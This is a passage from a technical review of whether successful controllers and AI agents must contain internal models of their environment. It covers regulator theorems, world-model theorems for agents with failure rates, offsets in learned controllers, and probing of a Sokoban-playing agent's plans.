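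A model of what happens in a closed loop can also be much simpler than a model of the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the environment holds a hidden bit and each step gives a noisy reading of it. The agent can either keep the bit or replace it with the result of a coin toss. Predicting the readings requires tracking how many more ones than zeros have appeared since the last toss. If the agent may keep the bit for any length of time, this difference has no limit, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But the controller in the example never keeps the bit for more than two steps in a row, so the difference stays between −3 and 3, and a finite model can predict everything that actually happens. The paper's definitions allow for chance. They also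 don't depend on whether the agent succeeds at anything, so they don't show that a successful agent contains the model.

### Regulation within a band

Virgo and colleagues drop autonomy. Their agent takes an action, receives a sensor reading and changes its state, and it may keep doing this forever. They call it a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* $R$, a non-empty set of joint states that lies within the good states and that the system never leaves once inside.

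For example, a simple thermostat should keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. It turns the heater off at 24 °C and on at 20 °C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. One regulating set pairs temperatures from 20 to 23 °C with the heater being on, and temperatures from 21 to 24 °C with it being off. The theorem turns this set into beliefs. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the temperature is between 20 and 23 °C, and when the heater is off, between 21 and 24 °C.

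These beliefs change consistently with the readings. For example, if the heater is on and the next reading is 24 °C, the thermostat switches to the state whose belief includes 24. Virgo and colleagues prove that the system never leaves a set of joint states if and only if the corresponding beliefs are consistent in this way. The proof takes only a few lines because the two conditions are nearly the same.

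A regulator's beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one unchanging belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases and conclude that the theorem gives no reason to design regulators by building a model first. This concedes the main point of Thobani's objection, since the theorem alone doesn't distinguish the detective from the doorstop.

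The theorem holds for any error band and doesn't require zero error. Widening the band never disqualifies a regulator, because the old regulating set still fits inside it. But as the band widens, devices that do less and less can qualify. If the temperature of a room never leaves the range from 5 to 35 °C and we accept that whole range, a device that does nothing counts as a good regulator.

But the thermostat must never let the temperature leave the band. Suppose a cold spell takes the room down to 17 °C once a year, whatever the thermostat does. The temperature then eventually leaves the band in every course of events, so there is no regulating set, and the theorem can't be used to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. The result covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance. This restriction matters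 even for very reliable devices. A thermostat with a 99.9% chance of staying within the band each hour, independently of the other hours, has a 37% chance of staying there for 1,000 hours and less than a 0.01% chance for 10,000.

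## World-model theorems that allow for failure

Virgo and colleagues' result applies only when a regulator has no chance of failing. Some recent theorems about AI agents apply even to agents that fail often, and use an agent's success rate to determine how accurate a model of its environment it must contain.

This line of work started with *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which shows that an agent must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect if it keeps doing well when its environment changes in many different ways. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. It proves that an agent that can achieve enough different goals contains an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Anybody who can give the agent goals and watch its choices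 can estimate these probabilities.

### Goals and failure rates

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, or $P$ for short. The agent always sees the current state and can reach every state from every other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any set of bounded-error estimates $\hat P$ of these probabilities.

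A goal is a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal specifies states or actions that must come about now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, $n$. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot can deal with a broken machine either by carrying out a fixed series of repair steps, each of which must have the right outcome, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

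The agent chooses its actions from the goal and from everything that has happened so far, without any randomness. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, a shortfall that machine-learning researchers call *regret*:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\Pr(\text{success of the best agent}).$$

If the best agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ achieves it at least 54% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth $n$.

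The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two options, because a goal can be deep without being informative. Suppose the robot must eventually reach the charger, then eventually the kitchen, and so on for fifty places. With unlimited time, a robot that moves at random succeeds with certainty, because it can get from any place to any other.

### Either-or questions

Suppose a robot has a green lamp, a red lamp and a worn button that opens a door with probability $P$ on each press. We give it the goal of flashing one lamp and then pressing the button ten times. If it flashes green, the door must open at most $k$ times, and if it flashes red, the door must open more than $k$ times.

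The general proof replaces the lamps with two different first actions, and the button with any action in any state. The agent has to return to that state between attempts. Each attempt takes two subgoals, so ten attempts plus the first action make a goal of depth 21.

For $P = 0.3$, the chances of success are as follows. The last column gives the smallest failure rate $\delta$ that would allow the robot to flash the worse lamp.

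| $k$ | Green: at most $k$ openings | Red: more than $k$ openings | $\delta$ that allows the worse choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.95 |

The best robot flashes red up to $k = 2$ and green from $k = 3$. If we raise $k$ step by step and first see green at $k = 3$, we can estimate $P$ as 3/10.

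A robot with a failure rate below 0.38 has to switch at the same place. With a failure rate of 0.9, the robot may flash either lamp for $k$ from 1 to 4, but it still has to flash red at $k = 0$ and green at $k = 5$. The first green flash therefore comes between $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, which puts the estimate between 0.1 and 0.5.

More presses narrow this range. With 1,000 presses and the same failure rate of 0.9, the first green flash must come between about 280 and 320, so the estimate is within 0.02 of the true value. The number of thresholds at which the robot can choose the wrong lamp and stay within the allowed failure rate grows only with the square root of the number of presses. At all other thresholds the wrong lamp almost never leads to success, so choosing it even once would exceed that rate.

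### The error bound

For any depth $n$ above 1 and any $\delta$ below 1, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with $P = 0.5$ this gives:

| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest error of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent must still contain a fairly accurate model if it achieves that rate on goals of depth 1,000.

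Richens and colleagues give a second formula for small $\delta$ and large $n$, in which the error shrinks like $\delta/\sqrt n + 1/n$. The two formulas seem to disagree, because when $\delta$ is zero the error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$ in the first but like $1/n$ in the second.

The proof shows that the two formulas are compatible, because both are upper limits on the same error. The first comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of the number of successes, so the formula holds for every $\delta$ below 1 but is loose when $\delta$ is small. With $\delta = 0$, the agent switches exactly at the median, which is never more than 1 away from the mean, so the estimate is off by only about $1/n$. The second formula reflects this smaller error by approximating the number of successes with a normal distribution, which is accurate only if $\delta$ is small and $nP(1-P)$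 is large.

For $P = 0.5$, depth 1,000 and $\delta = 0.04$, the first formula gives 0.023, while the second, with the constants from the proof, gives about 0.007. Only the first is valid for $\delta = 0.9$.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1 the first formula divides by zero and gives no information. Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that this limitation is real, not just a weakness of the proof. They consider a *myopic* agent, whose goals all concern the next state. Even if it performs optimally on all of them, no procedure can use its choices to narrow down any transition probability.

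In an environment where every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal for every myopic goal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the choices can never rule out such an environment, so each probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

A myopic agent's choices still contain some information. If the agent takes action $a$ to reach a certain state, $a$ is at least as likely as any other action to lead there. The agent needs only this ranking, not the probabilities behind it.

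### An experiment with agents that break the assumptions

Few real agents have a failure rate below 1 on every goal. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when this condition is not met, using a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, and retrained them ten times for each amount of experience. They then used a simpler procedure to query the agents, in which an agent chooses between trying for some number of successes in a row and trying for some number of failures in a row.

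Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with the following average errors:

| Steps of experience | Questions up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

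Agents with more experience also kept their average regret within 0.04 on deeper goals. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the greatest depth at which they did so, the same rate as in the theorem.

The experiment doesn't show that an agent without an explicit model would acquire one, because its agents were built to use models. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned its actions with these estimates. The experiment does show that the questioning procedure can recover a model from behaviour, since the procedure had no access to the estimates. The remaining error in the table is probably the error in the agents' own estimates, which would explain why questions deeper than 50 hardly reduce it.

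### Average performance

Tests of an agent usually measure its average performance, so they can't rule out complete failure on some goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) therefore assumes only that regret is small on average over all the either-or questions. The agent may also choose at random, for instance by flashing green 70% of the time.

Let $\bar\delta$ be the average regret, and let $n$ now be the number of attempts instead of the depth. The average error of the recovered probabilities is then at most

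$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right),\qquad t_\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and ½, separates close questions from clear ones. A question is clear if the better option's chance of success exceeds 50% by at least $\gamma$, and close otherwise. A wrong choice on a close question adds little regret, so low regret doesn't show which option the agent favours. But close questions make up a shrinking share of all questions as $n$ grows, which gives the first term. A wrong choice on a clear question adds a lot of regret, so low average regret means that such choices are rare, and the second term accounts for them.

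With $\gamma = 0.25$, $n = 100$ and $\bar\delta = 0.05$, the first term is 0.173 and the second is 0.075, so the bound is about 0.25. Raising $n$ to 10,000 reduces the first term to 0.017 but leaves the second at 0.075. A larger $\gamma$ can lower the second term, but only to slightly above $\bar\delta$.

A better proof could not remove this floor. An agent could know 95% of the transition probabilities perfectly and have the other 5% completely wrong, because it treats transitions that never happen as certain. It would fail nearly every question about those transitions, so its average regret would be about 0.05. The average error of the recovered probabilities would also be about 0.05, however long the goals were. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error goes to zero as goals get longer, even for $\delta = 0.9$, because the theorem assumes that the agent never fails completely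 on any question.

### Agents that choose at random

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the requirement on every goal but lets the agent choose at random. The theorem then needs a failure rate below ½, because a robot can achieve ½ without knowing anything about the door. If it picks its lamp by tossing a coin, it is right half the time, since for each question, one of the two lamps would succeed. The best agent can at most succeed every time, so the robot's failure rate relative to that agent is at most ½.

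For this reason, the results for $\delta = 0.9$ depend heavily on the assumption that the agent never randomises. The coin-tossing robot has no model, yet it does much better than $\delta = 0.9$ requires. A deterministic agent can't do the same by guessing, because if its choice on a clear question is wrong, it is wrong every time. Many trained agents choose at random, and a success rate of a tenth of the best possible doesn't show that they have a model.

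Below ½, the loss is moderate. For $P = 0.5$, 500 attempts and $\delta = 0.04$, Cifuentes's bound is 0.030, compared with 0.023 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough for deterministic agents. Each question is a choice between trying for some number of successes in a row and trying for some number of failures in a row. Suppose an optimal agent would rather try for three failures in a row than for one success, but would rather try for one success than for four failures. Then $P$ is at most $(1-P)^3$ and at least $(1-P)^4$, so $P$ is between 0.276 and 0.318. With these questions, the error shrinks like $\log n/n$.

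### Hidden states and memory

In all of these results, the agent sees the full state of the environment. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if part of the state is hidden.

Nayebi has the agent bet on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions, and then the actions take place. Low average regret implies that the agent rarely bets wrong when one outcome is clearly more likely. These bets reveal only which outcome is more likely, not how likely it is, because an optimal agent makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. But if the agent can choose a lottery with known odds instead, the odds at which it switches reveal its estimate of the observation's probability.

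Another theorem concerns memory. Suppose a robot is in a corridor that looks the same on two floors, and it bets on whether the door at the end is open. The door is open 80% of the time on the first floor and 20% of the time on the second. If the robot doesn't remember which floor it is on, it must bet the same way on both. Always betting "open" succeeds 80% of the time on the first floor but only 20% on the second, where betting "closed" would succeed 80% of the time. As a fraction of the best success rate, its regret is 0 on the first floor and 0.75 on the second, an average of 0.375. Betting at random gives the same average. A robot with lower average regret must therefore have something in its memory that differs between the floors. Nayebi proves this for any two histories that look alike at the end but call for opposite bets.

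Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent that has to work in several environments without knowing which one it is in. Suppose that to do well in either of two environments, the agent must pass through the same state but take a different action there. Suppose also that the wrong action loses 10 points, and that the agent scores at most 1 point below the best possible in either environment. If every good agent reaches the state and delays don't matter, an observer who saw only the agent's memory at that point could tell the two environments apart at least 90% of the time. Yamin and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't let the observer recover transition probabilities, which also requires the memory to be good enough to predict the results of a range of one-step test goals.

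The controller that multiplies the error by $k\sin k$ has this kind of memory, because $k$ settles at different values for plants that need opposite actions. The controller distinguishes these plants without containing a model of the exosystem.

Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities remain recoverable when states are hidden, even if all states look identical. This is possible because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent only needs to know in advance which first choice is more likely to succeed. After that it can move at random, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it did. Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent need not know the hidden probabilities if the goals refer to observations instead.

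### Commitment and feedback

In regulation, a controller with enough gain can keep the error within any positive tolerance without a model, but in the theorems about agents, a model is still necessary at failure rates well above zero. The explanation of this difference below is an analysis, not a result from either field.

In exact regulation, the controller has to act without an error signal, and allowing small errors gives it a signal to amplify. In the either-or questions, the agent also has to act without an error signal, but because of the order of events. The robot has to flash a lamp before it first presses the button, when there is no error yet to amplify. A higher permitted failure rate lets the robot flash the wrong lamp at more thresholds, but it still has to choose the lamp before it presses the button.

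If the robot instead presses the button ten times first and then flashes a lamp, it no longer needs a model. It can count how often the door opened and flash the right lamp every time, whatever $P$ is. It needs memory for the count but no information about $P$, because, like a relay, it can get what it needs from the world when it needs it.

Some cases are intermediate. If the robot may try the button 100 times before the task starts, it can estimate $P$ to within about 0.05 and answer most questions well without earlier knowledge. In regulation, delay has a similar effect, because the controller outputs each action before it receives a measurement of the result.

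Regulation without feedback is much like the either-or questions. With a larger tolerance, the engineer who fixed the input in advance could know the plant less accurately, but still had to know something about it.

The number of goals also matters, because it determines how much the agent has to know. A robot that only ever faces the question for $k = 3$ can always flash green. Its success shows only that the number of openings is more likely than not to be at most 3. To work out $P$ we need the answers for many values of $k$, and to work out the whole model we need them for every transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, which means about 200,000 questions with 100 attempts each.

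Success at many different goals does not imply an internal model unless the goals also require committing to an action before feedback shows which action is right. A funnel controller can follow many references using the same knowledge, because the error always shows which way to push. In the either-or questions, the right first action depends on both $k$ and $P$, and the robot must choose it when nothing it can observe reveals $P$.

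### Is there a model-free path?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. On this view, all intelligent behaviour can arise from continually looking at the world and reacting to it, without an internal copy. Richens and colleagues grant that the success of *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without an explicit model, largely supports Brooks. But they point to growing evidence that such agents learn models implicitly, and conclude from their theorem that there is no model-free path to general agents.

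The theorem supports this conclusion for agents it defines as general, meaning those that do well on all the goals from the first step. It doesn't contradict Brooks about tasks in which the agent can look, act and correct itself, and high-gain control shows that he was right about a large class of these tasks. His claim that all intelligent behaviour can arise this way is much harder to defend, because some choices can't wait for feedback. For example, the maintenance robot may have no time left to find an engineer after a failed repair.

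How much of the disagreement remains depends on how often an agent faces such choices. An agent that can practise easily, or undo its mistakes, can learn what it needs during the task. Richens and colleagues accept something close to this. They expect that in environments too complex to model in advance, agents will have to learn while they act, and will be limited by how fast they can interact with the world.

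In machine learning, "model-free" describes how an agent learns, and the theorem doesn't rule out learning that way. It implies that any successful method, model-free or not, must produce an agent whose behaviour contains the information in a model. Richens and colleagues see this as a reason to build explicit models, since the agent has to learn the information anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that explicit models are no harder to learn than implicit ones, which the theorem doesn't address.

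### What the recovered model leaves out

An observer can recover the model from the agent's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to make them. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The 200,000 answers could come from a lookup table, but the table would still have to contain the right information. The questioning procedure is the same for every environment and has no data about any of them, so everything it recovers must come from the agent. This makes the result stronger than the abstract internal model principle, under which a rock on a beach can count as a model of the waves even though it couldn't answer the questions.

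Conversely, an agent may have a good model but plan badly with it. The theorem then guarantees nothing, and the questions may not reveal what the agent knows.

Even perfect transition probabilities leave out some facts about cause and effect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a light comes on, and the agent's switch either does nothing or reverses the result of the toss. In both cases the light comes on half the time, whatever the agent does, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the light came on, then with the switch in the other position it would still have come on in the first case and stayed off in the second. Nayebi uses an example of this form to show that no amount of success on these goals reveals what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

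Richens and colleagues describe a related gap between their theorem and the earlier one by Richens and Everitt. If a barometer falls whenever a storm arrives, the transition probabilities don't show which causes the other. An agent that pursues different goals in an unchanging environment doesn't need to know this, unlike one that must cope with somebody tampering with the barometer. Coping with changed environments therefore takes more knowledge than coping with new goals.

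Finally, the agent may never have learned about rare events. For a transition that happens once in a thousand times, the bound on the error at depth 1,000 and $\delta = 0.9$ is 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so an agent that treats the transition as impossible can satisfy the theorem. At this failure rate, the agent would have to succeed on goals with about two million subgoals before the formula guaranteed the probability to within 10%.

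## What trained controllers and agents show

The theorems take an agent's performance as given, whether zero error or a certain success rate on every goal. Anyone applying them to a trained system has to estimate that performance from a finite number of tests.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability $\pi$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through $N$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-\pi)^N$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, derives an upper confidence limit for $\pi$ from this expression. For 95% confidence, the limit is

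$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac3N.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and no number of trials lowers it to zero. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Testing can therefore never confirm that a system always succeeds. The limited precision of instruments is a second reason that testing can't confirm zero error. A proportional cruise controller with a gain of 25,000 would leave an error of 0.04 m/s on our hill, which a speedometer that reads to the nearest 0.1 m/s can't distinguish from zero. When nobody saw any harm in a trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how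 long. The same questions apply to tests of controllers. If engineers record a car's speed once a minute, they miss short surges, and if they stop after ten minutes, they miss a slow drift.

The rule of three also limits what we can conclude from the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires some success on every goal. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions already gave about 200,000 either-or questions. An agent that chooses correctly on 300 randomly selected questions may still choose wrongly on 1% of the full set, or about 2,000 questions, which is enough for it to be completely wrong about 20 of the environment's 2,000 transitions. This is less of a problem for Nayebi's theorem, which requires only a small average regret, because average regret can't exceed the share of wrong choices.

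### Three kinds of tolerance

"Good within a tolerance" can mean that the error is small at every moment, that it is small on average, or that large failures are rare. For example, two cars might each have a set speed of 30 m/s. One is always 0.2 m/s too slow, while the other holds exactly 30 m/s 99% of the time and is 20 m/s too slow the rest of the time. Both have an average error of 0.2 m/s, but only the first has a small error at every moment.

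The first car could have a proportional controller. The second must hold its speed without any error for long stretches, so its controller needs an integrator or a stored number. In this example, only the car with occasional large failures performs in a way that points to an internal model, and this difference can't be seen in the average error.

The bounds from control theory concern the error at every moment after early transients fade. Nayebi's theorem concerns an average, and the rule of three concerns the frequency of failures. A result about one of these quantities doesn't carry over to another without further assumptions.

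### Offsets in learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each. An algorithm then adjusts the controller, typically a neural network, to increase the reward. Controllers trained this way often settle near the target instead of on it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) describes such steady-state errors as common in learned quadrotor control. *Mid-flight Propeller Failure Detection and Control of Propeller-deficient Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a small constant offset in position and suggests that a bias in the network may cause it.

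Many of these networks are *feed-forward*, meaning their output depends only on their present inputs. Such a network can amplify the error, as a proportional controller does, or learn a fixed action for each target, like the engineer who calculated the input in advance. In general, neither approach gives exactly zero error when the plant changes.

The reward may add to the problem. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) studies rewards that penalise the square of the error. Under such a reward, reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the reward by only 0.0003, which gives training little signal near the target. If the penalty is the square root of the error, the same reduction raises the reward by 0.041.

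However, a square-root penalty doesn't remove the offset. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, used one on two simulated plants. In the first, an inverter had to hold a small power grid's voltage steady while the load changed. In the second, the controller had to make an electric motor's currents follow their references. Both controllers worked in rotating coordinates, which turn the sinusoidal signals into constants. The designers had thus already dealt with the oscillation, and an integrator was the right internal model for the constant signals that remained.

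For each plant, Weber and colleagues trained 550 plain agents and 550 agents with an integrator added by hand. They tested the best agent of each kind on 20 constant loads or references, ignoring the first part of each run. The scores below are averages of the square root of the error, where the error is a fraction of the largest permitted voltage or current.

| Plant | Network alone | Network with integrator | Conventional controller with integral action |
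| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power grid | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The integrator cuts the score by 48% for the grid and 62% for the motor. The paper reports improvements of 52% and 38%, but these are the shares of the score that remain. The error falls by more than the score. If the motor's error were constant over time, the integrator would reduce it from 1.5% of the limit to 0.22%.

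The conventional controller does far better on the motor, although both controllers contain an integrator. A likely reason is that its integrator accumulates the error itself. In Weber and colleagues' design, the integrator accumulates a second output of the network, so the loop settles where that output is zero. The network has to learn to make this output zero exactly when the error is zero, and any inaccuracy leaves an offset. The grid simulation includes measurement noise, which probably hides this difference.

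The integrator also slowed learning and made the agents vary more. On the motor, the median agent without an integrator did slightly better than the median agent with one.

Controllers designed from a model can also leave such offsets. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compares controllers for a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. One is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design calculated from a model of the plant. Without an integral term, it left a large vertical offset and never stayed within 5 mm of the target for the required time. Adding one let it settle in about 79 milliseconds and cut its error score, which gives more weight to late errors, roughly tenfold. The learned policy left only a small undershoot. With an integral term added, it had the lowest error score in the comparison but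 used moderately more actuator effort.

### Averages and leaks

Several designers gave their networks something weaker than an integrator. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) addresses a significant bias in the plasma current that earlier learned policies had left on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. Those policies were feed-forward networks, so they couldn't accumulate the error. Tracey and colleagues gave the network the average error since the start of the run as an extra input. In one-second simulations, with three training runs for each version, this reduced the bias considerably, while the errors in the plasma's shape became slightly larger.

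In the long run, though, an average of the error works like a higher gain, not like an integral. If the error stays constant, the average comes to equal it, so the network receives the same number twice. If the error goes to zero, so does the average, and the network no longer receives anything that could sustain a correction.

The quadcopter with the constant offset also used an average. Its network received the measured position plus the mean of 15 recent positions. Suppose the network always steers this sum to 2 cm instead of 0. The quadcopter then settles at 1 cm, where the position and the average add up to 2 cm. Without the average it would settle at 2 cm, so the average halves the offset but doesn't remove it.

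The multi-agent quadrotor design uses a leaky integral, $\dot z = -0.01z + e$, to keep the integral from growing too large. For a constant error, $z$ stops growing at 100 times the error. The leaky integral makes the remaining error small but in general not zero, as leaky integrators in cells do.

### Integral action outside the network

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adviser-Actor-Critic*, left the network unchanged and adjusted its target. Their "adviser" is an ordinary controller with an integral term that gives the network a modified error in place of the true one. If a robot always stops 1 cm short, the adviser can set a false target 1 cm beyond the real one. The adviser lowered the steady-state error in simulations of a mass on a spring, a robot arm and a quadcopter. In a test on a real quadcopter, the aircraft reached a commanded roll of 5° only with the adviser.

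Flight tests of a small fixed-wing aircraft suggest why it may help to keep the integral outside the learned network. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports that the network learned to use integral action against disturbances in the simulator, but a constant offset appeared in real flight. The researchers tried a pure integrator, separate integration with learned gains, different rewards and extra disturbances during training. Some of these reduced the offset, but none removed it. They eliminated it by estimating the offset and adding the estimate to the reference.

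In theory, the pure integrator should have removed the offset. But a network can stop responding to the integrator's value once it exceeds any value that occurred in training. The value then keeps growing while the aircraft stays off target, and the loop as a whole isn't stable in the sense the theorem requires. This may explain part of the result.

When the tolerance is loose, integral action may make no visible difference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Quadcopter Controller* (2024), a quadcopter flew a circle with a radius of 1 metre in six seconds. The learned policy, which had no integral memory, had a tracking error of 0.18 m, the same as a conventional controller with an integral term. The right internal model for this motion is an oscillator with a period of six seconds, not an integrator.

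### Did any network develop an integrator unaided?

None of these studies shows a network developing an integrator on its own. Wherever integral action reduced an offset, a designer had supplied the integral.

Some of the networks may have had the means to build one. Weber and colleagues list the previous action among their networks' inputs. With that input, even a feed-forward network can act as an integrator by using the rule

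$$u_t = a\,u_{t-1} + \kappa e_t,\qquad a = 1.$$

But $a$ has to be exactly 1. Take a plant whose output is the input plus a constant disturbance, and let $\kappa = 0.1$. With $a = 0.99$, about 9% of the disturbance remains, and with $a = 0.999$, about 1%. Under a quadratic penalty and a disturbance of size 1, raising $a$ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the penalty by about 0.008, and raising it the rest of the way to 1 reduces it by only another 0.0001. Training by small steps towards higher reward is therefore likely to end with a leaky integrator, even if it finds the right kind of rule.

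A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, could also learn to accumulate the error. Tracey and colleagues decided against using one because it might fit the simulator's dynamics too closely. *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2023) reports that hand-built summaries of past data, based on conventional controllers, often gave strong and robust policies despite being far simpler than earlier methods.

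*Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closest to showing structure learned unaided. Its recurrent networks learned to estimate a valid state of the plant, which is a kind of dynamic model, but of the plant rather than the exosystem. In *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023), recurrent agents trained with disturbances that follow a pattern in time coped better with unfamiliar wheel slip on a rover than agents trained without disturbances. The agents may only have learned to react well to the disturbance, so their better performance doesn't show that they had learned to generate it.

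### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers can find out what a network has learned by reading its internal activity and then changing it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent therefore often has to commit to a move before the consequences are visible, as in the either-or questions.

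The agent is a recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before each move. Unlike the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment, it has no explicit model. Yet agents of this type do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which plans with a learned model. The agent still can't solve some levels.

Bush and colleagues looked for predictions with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than probes that received only the board. Over the whole board, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues interpret as a plan. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions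 became more accurate during the wait, although the board had not changed.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as never taken and the long route as the next move. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

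| Route changed | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is better evidence of internal structure than a high game score, because changing the agent's internal activity in these levels changed what it did. A match between internal activity and later events could, on its own, be a mere correlation, as with the rock on the beach.

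The plan contains the agent's expected moves and their effects on the boxes. It isn't a complete world model, because it needn't contain what would happen after moves the agent isn't considering. Bush and colleagues define planning as requiring an agent to predict the consequences of its actions, but not to have an explicit model of the environment. The result also fits the view that commitment matters more than accuracy as such, but the agents' tasks all involve commitment, so it can't show what would happen without commitment.

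### Heuristics

A network can also do well without any single procedure that covers the whole task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with certain digits, and make the matching answers more likely. One neuron, for instance, promotes answers such as "5" and "005". The model reaches the correct answer by combining many such partial rules, rather than by a method like the digit-by-digit addition with carrying taught in school.

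Heuristics are closer to the stored table in Marconi and Praly's regulator than to either kind of controller discussed so far. They don't amplify an error signal, because the model receives none before it answers, and they don't run a copy of the process that produces the right answer. When rare failures are tolerated, heuristics can leave gaps that tests may miss. A set of rules that fails on 1% of problems has about a 5% chance of answering 300 random problems without a mistake.

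In this respect the Sokoban study has an advantage over a test score. Its interventions worked in levels that Bush and colleagues had designed, and the agent also formed plans in levels unlike those it had trained on, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. A large enough set of heuristics could in principle produce the same results, but it would need rules for many situations that never occurred in training.

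### What the experiments have not separated

The theory predicts that a tight tolerance favours an internal model when gain is limited or reactions are slow, and when tasks require commitment. To test this, researchers would need to vary the tolerance, the gain or reaction time, and the diversity of tasks one at a time, and examine the trained networks after each change. None of the studies above does this. Bush and colleagues say researchers still need to understand how the network's architecture and the environment's dynamics contribute to the emergence of planning.

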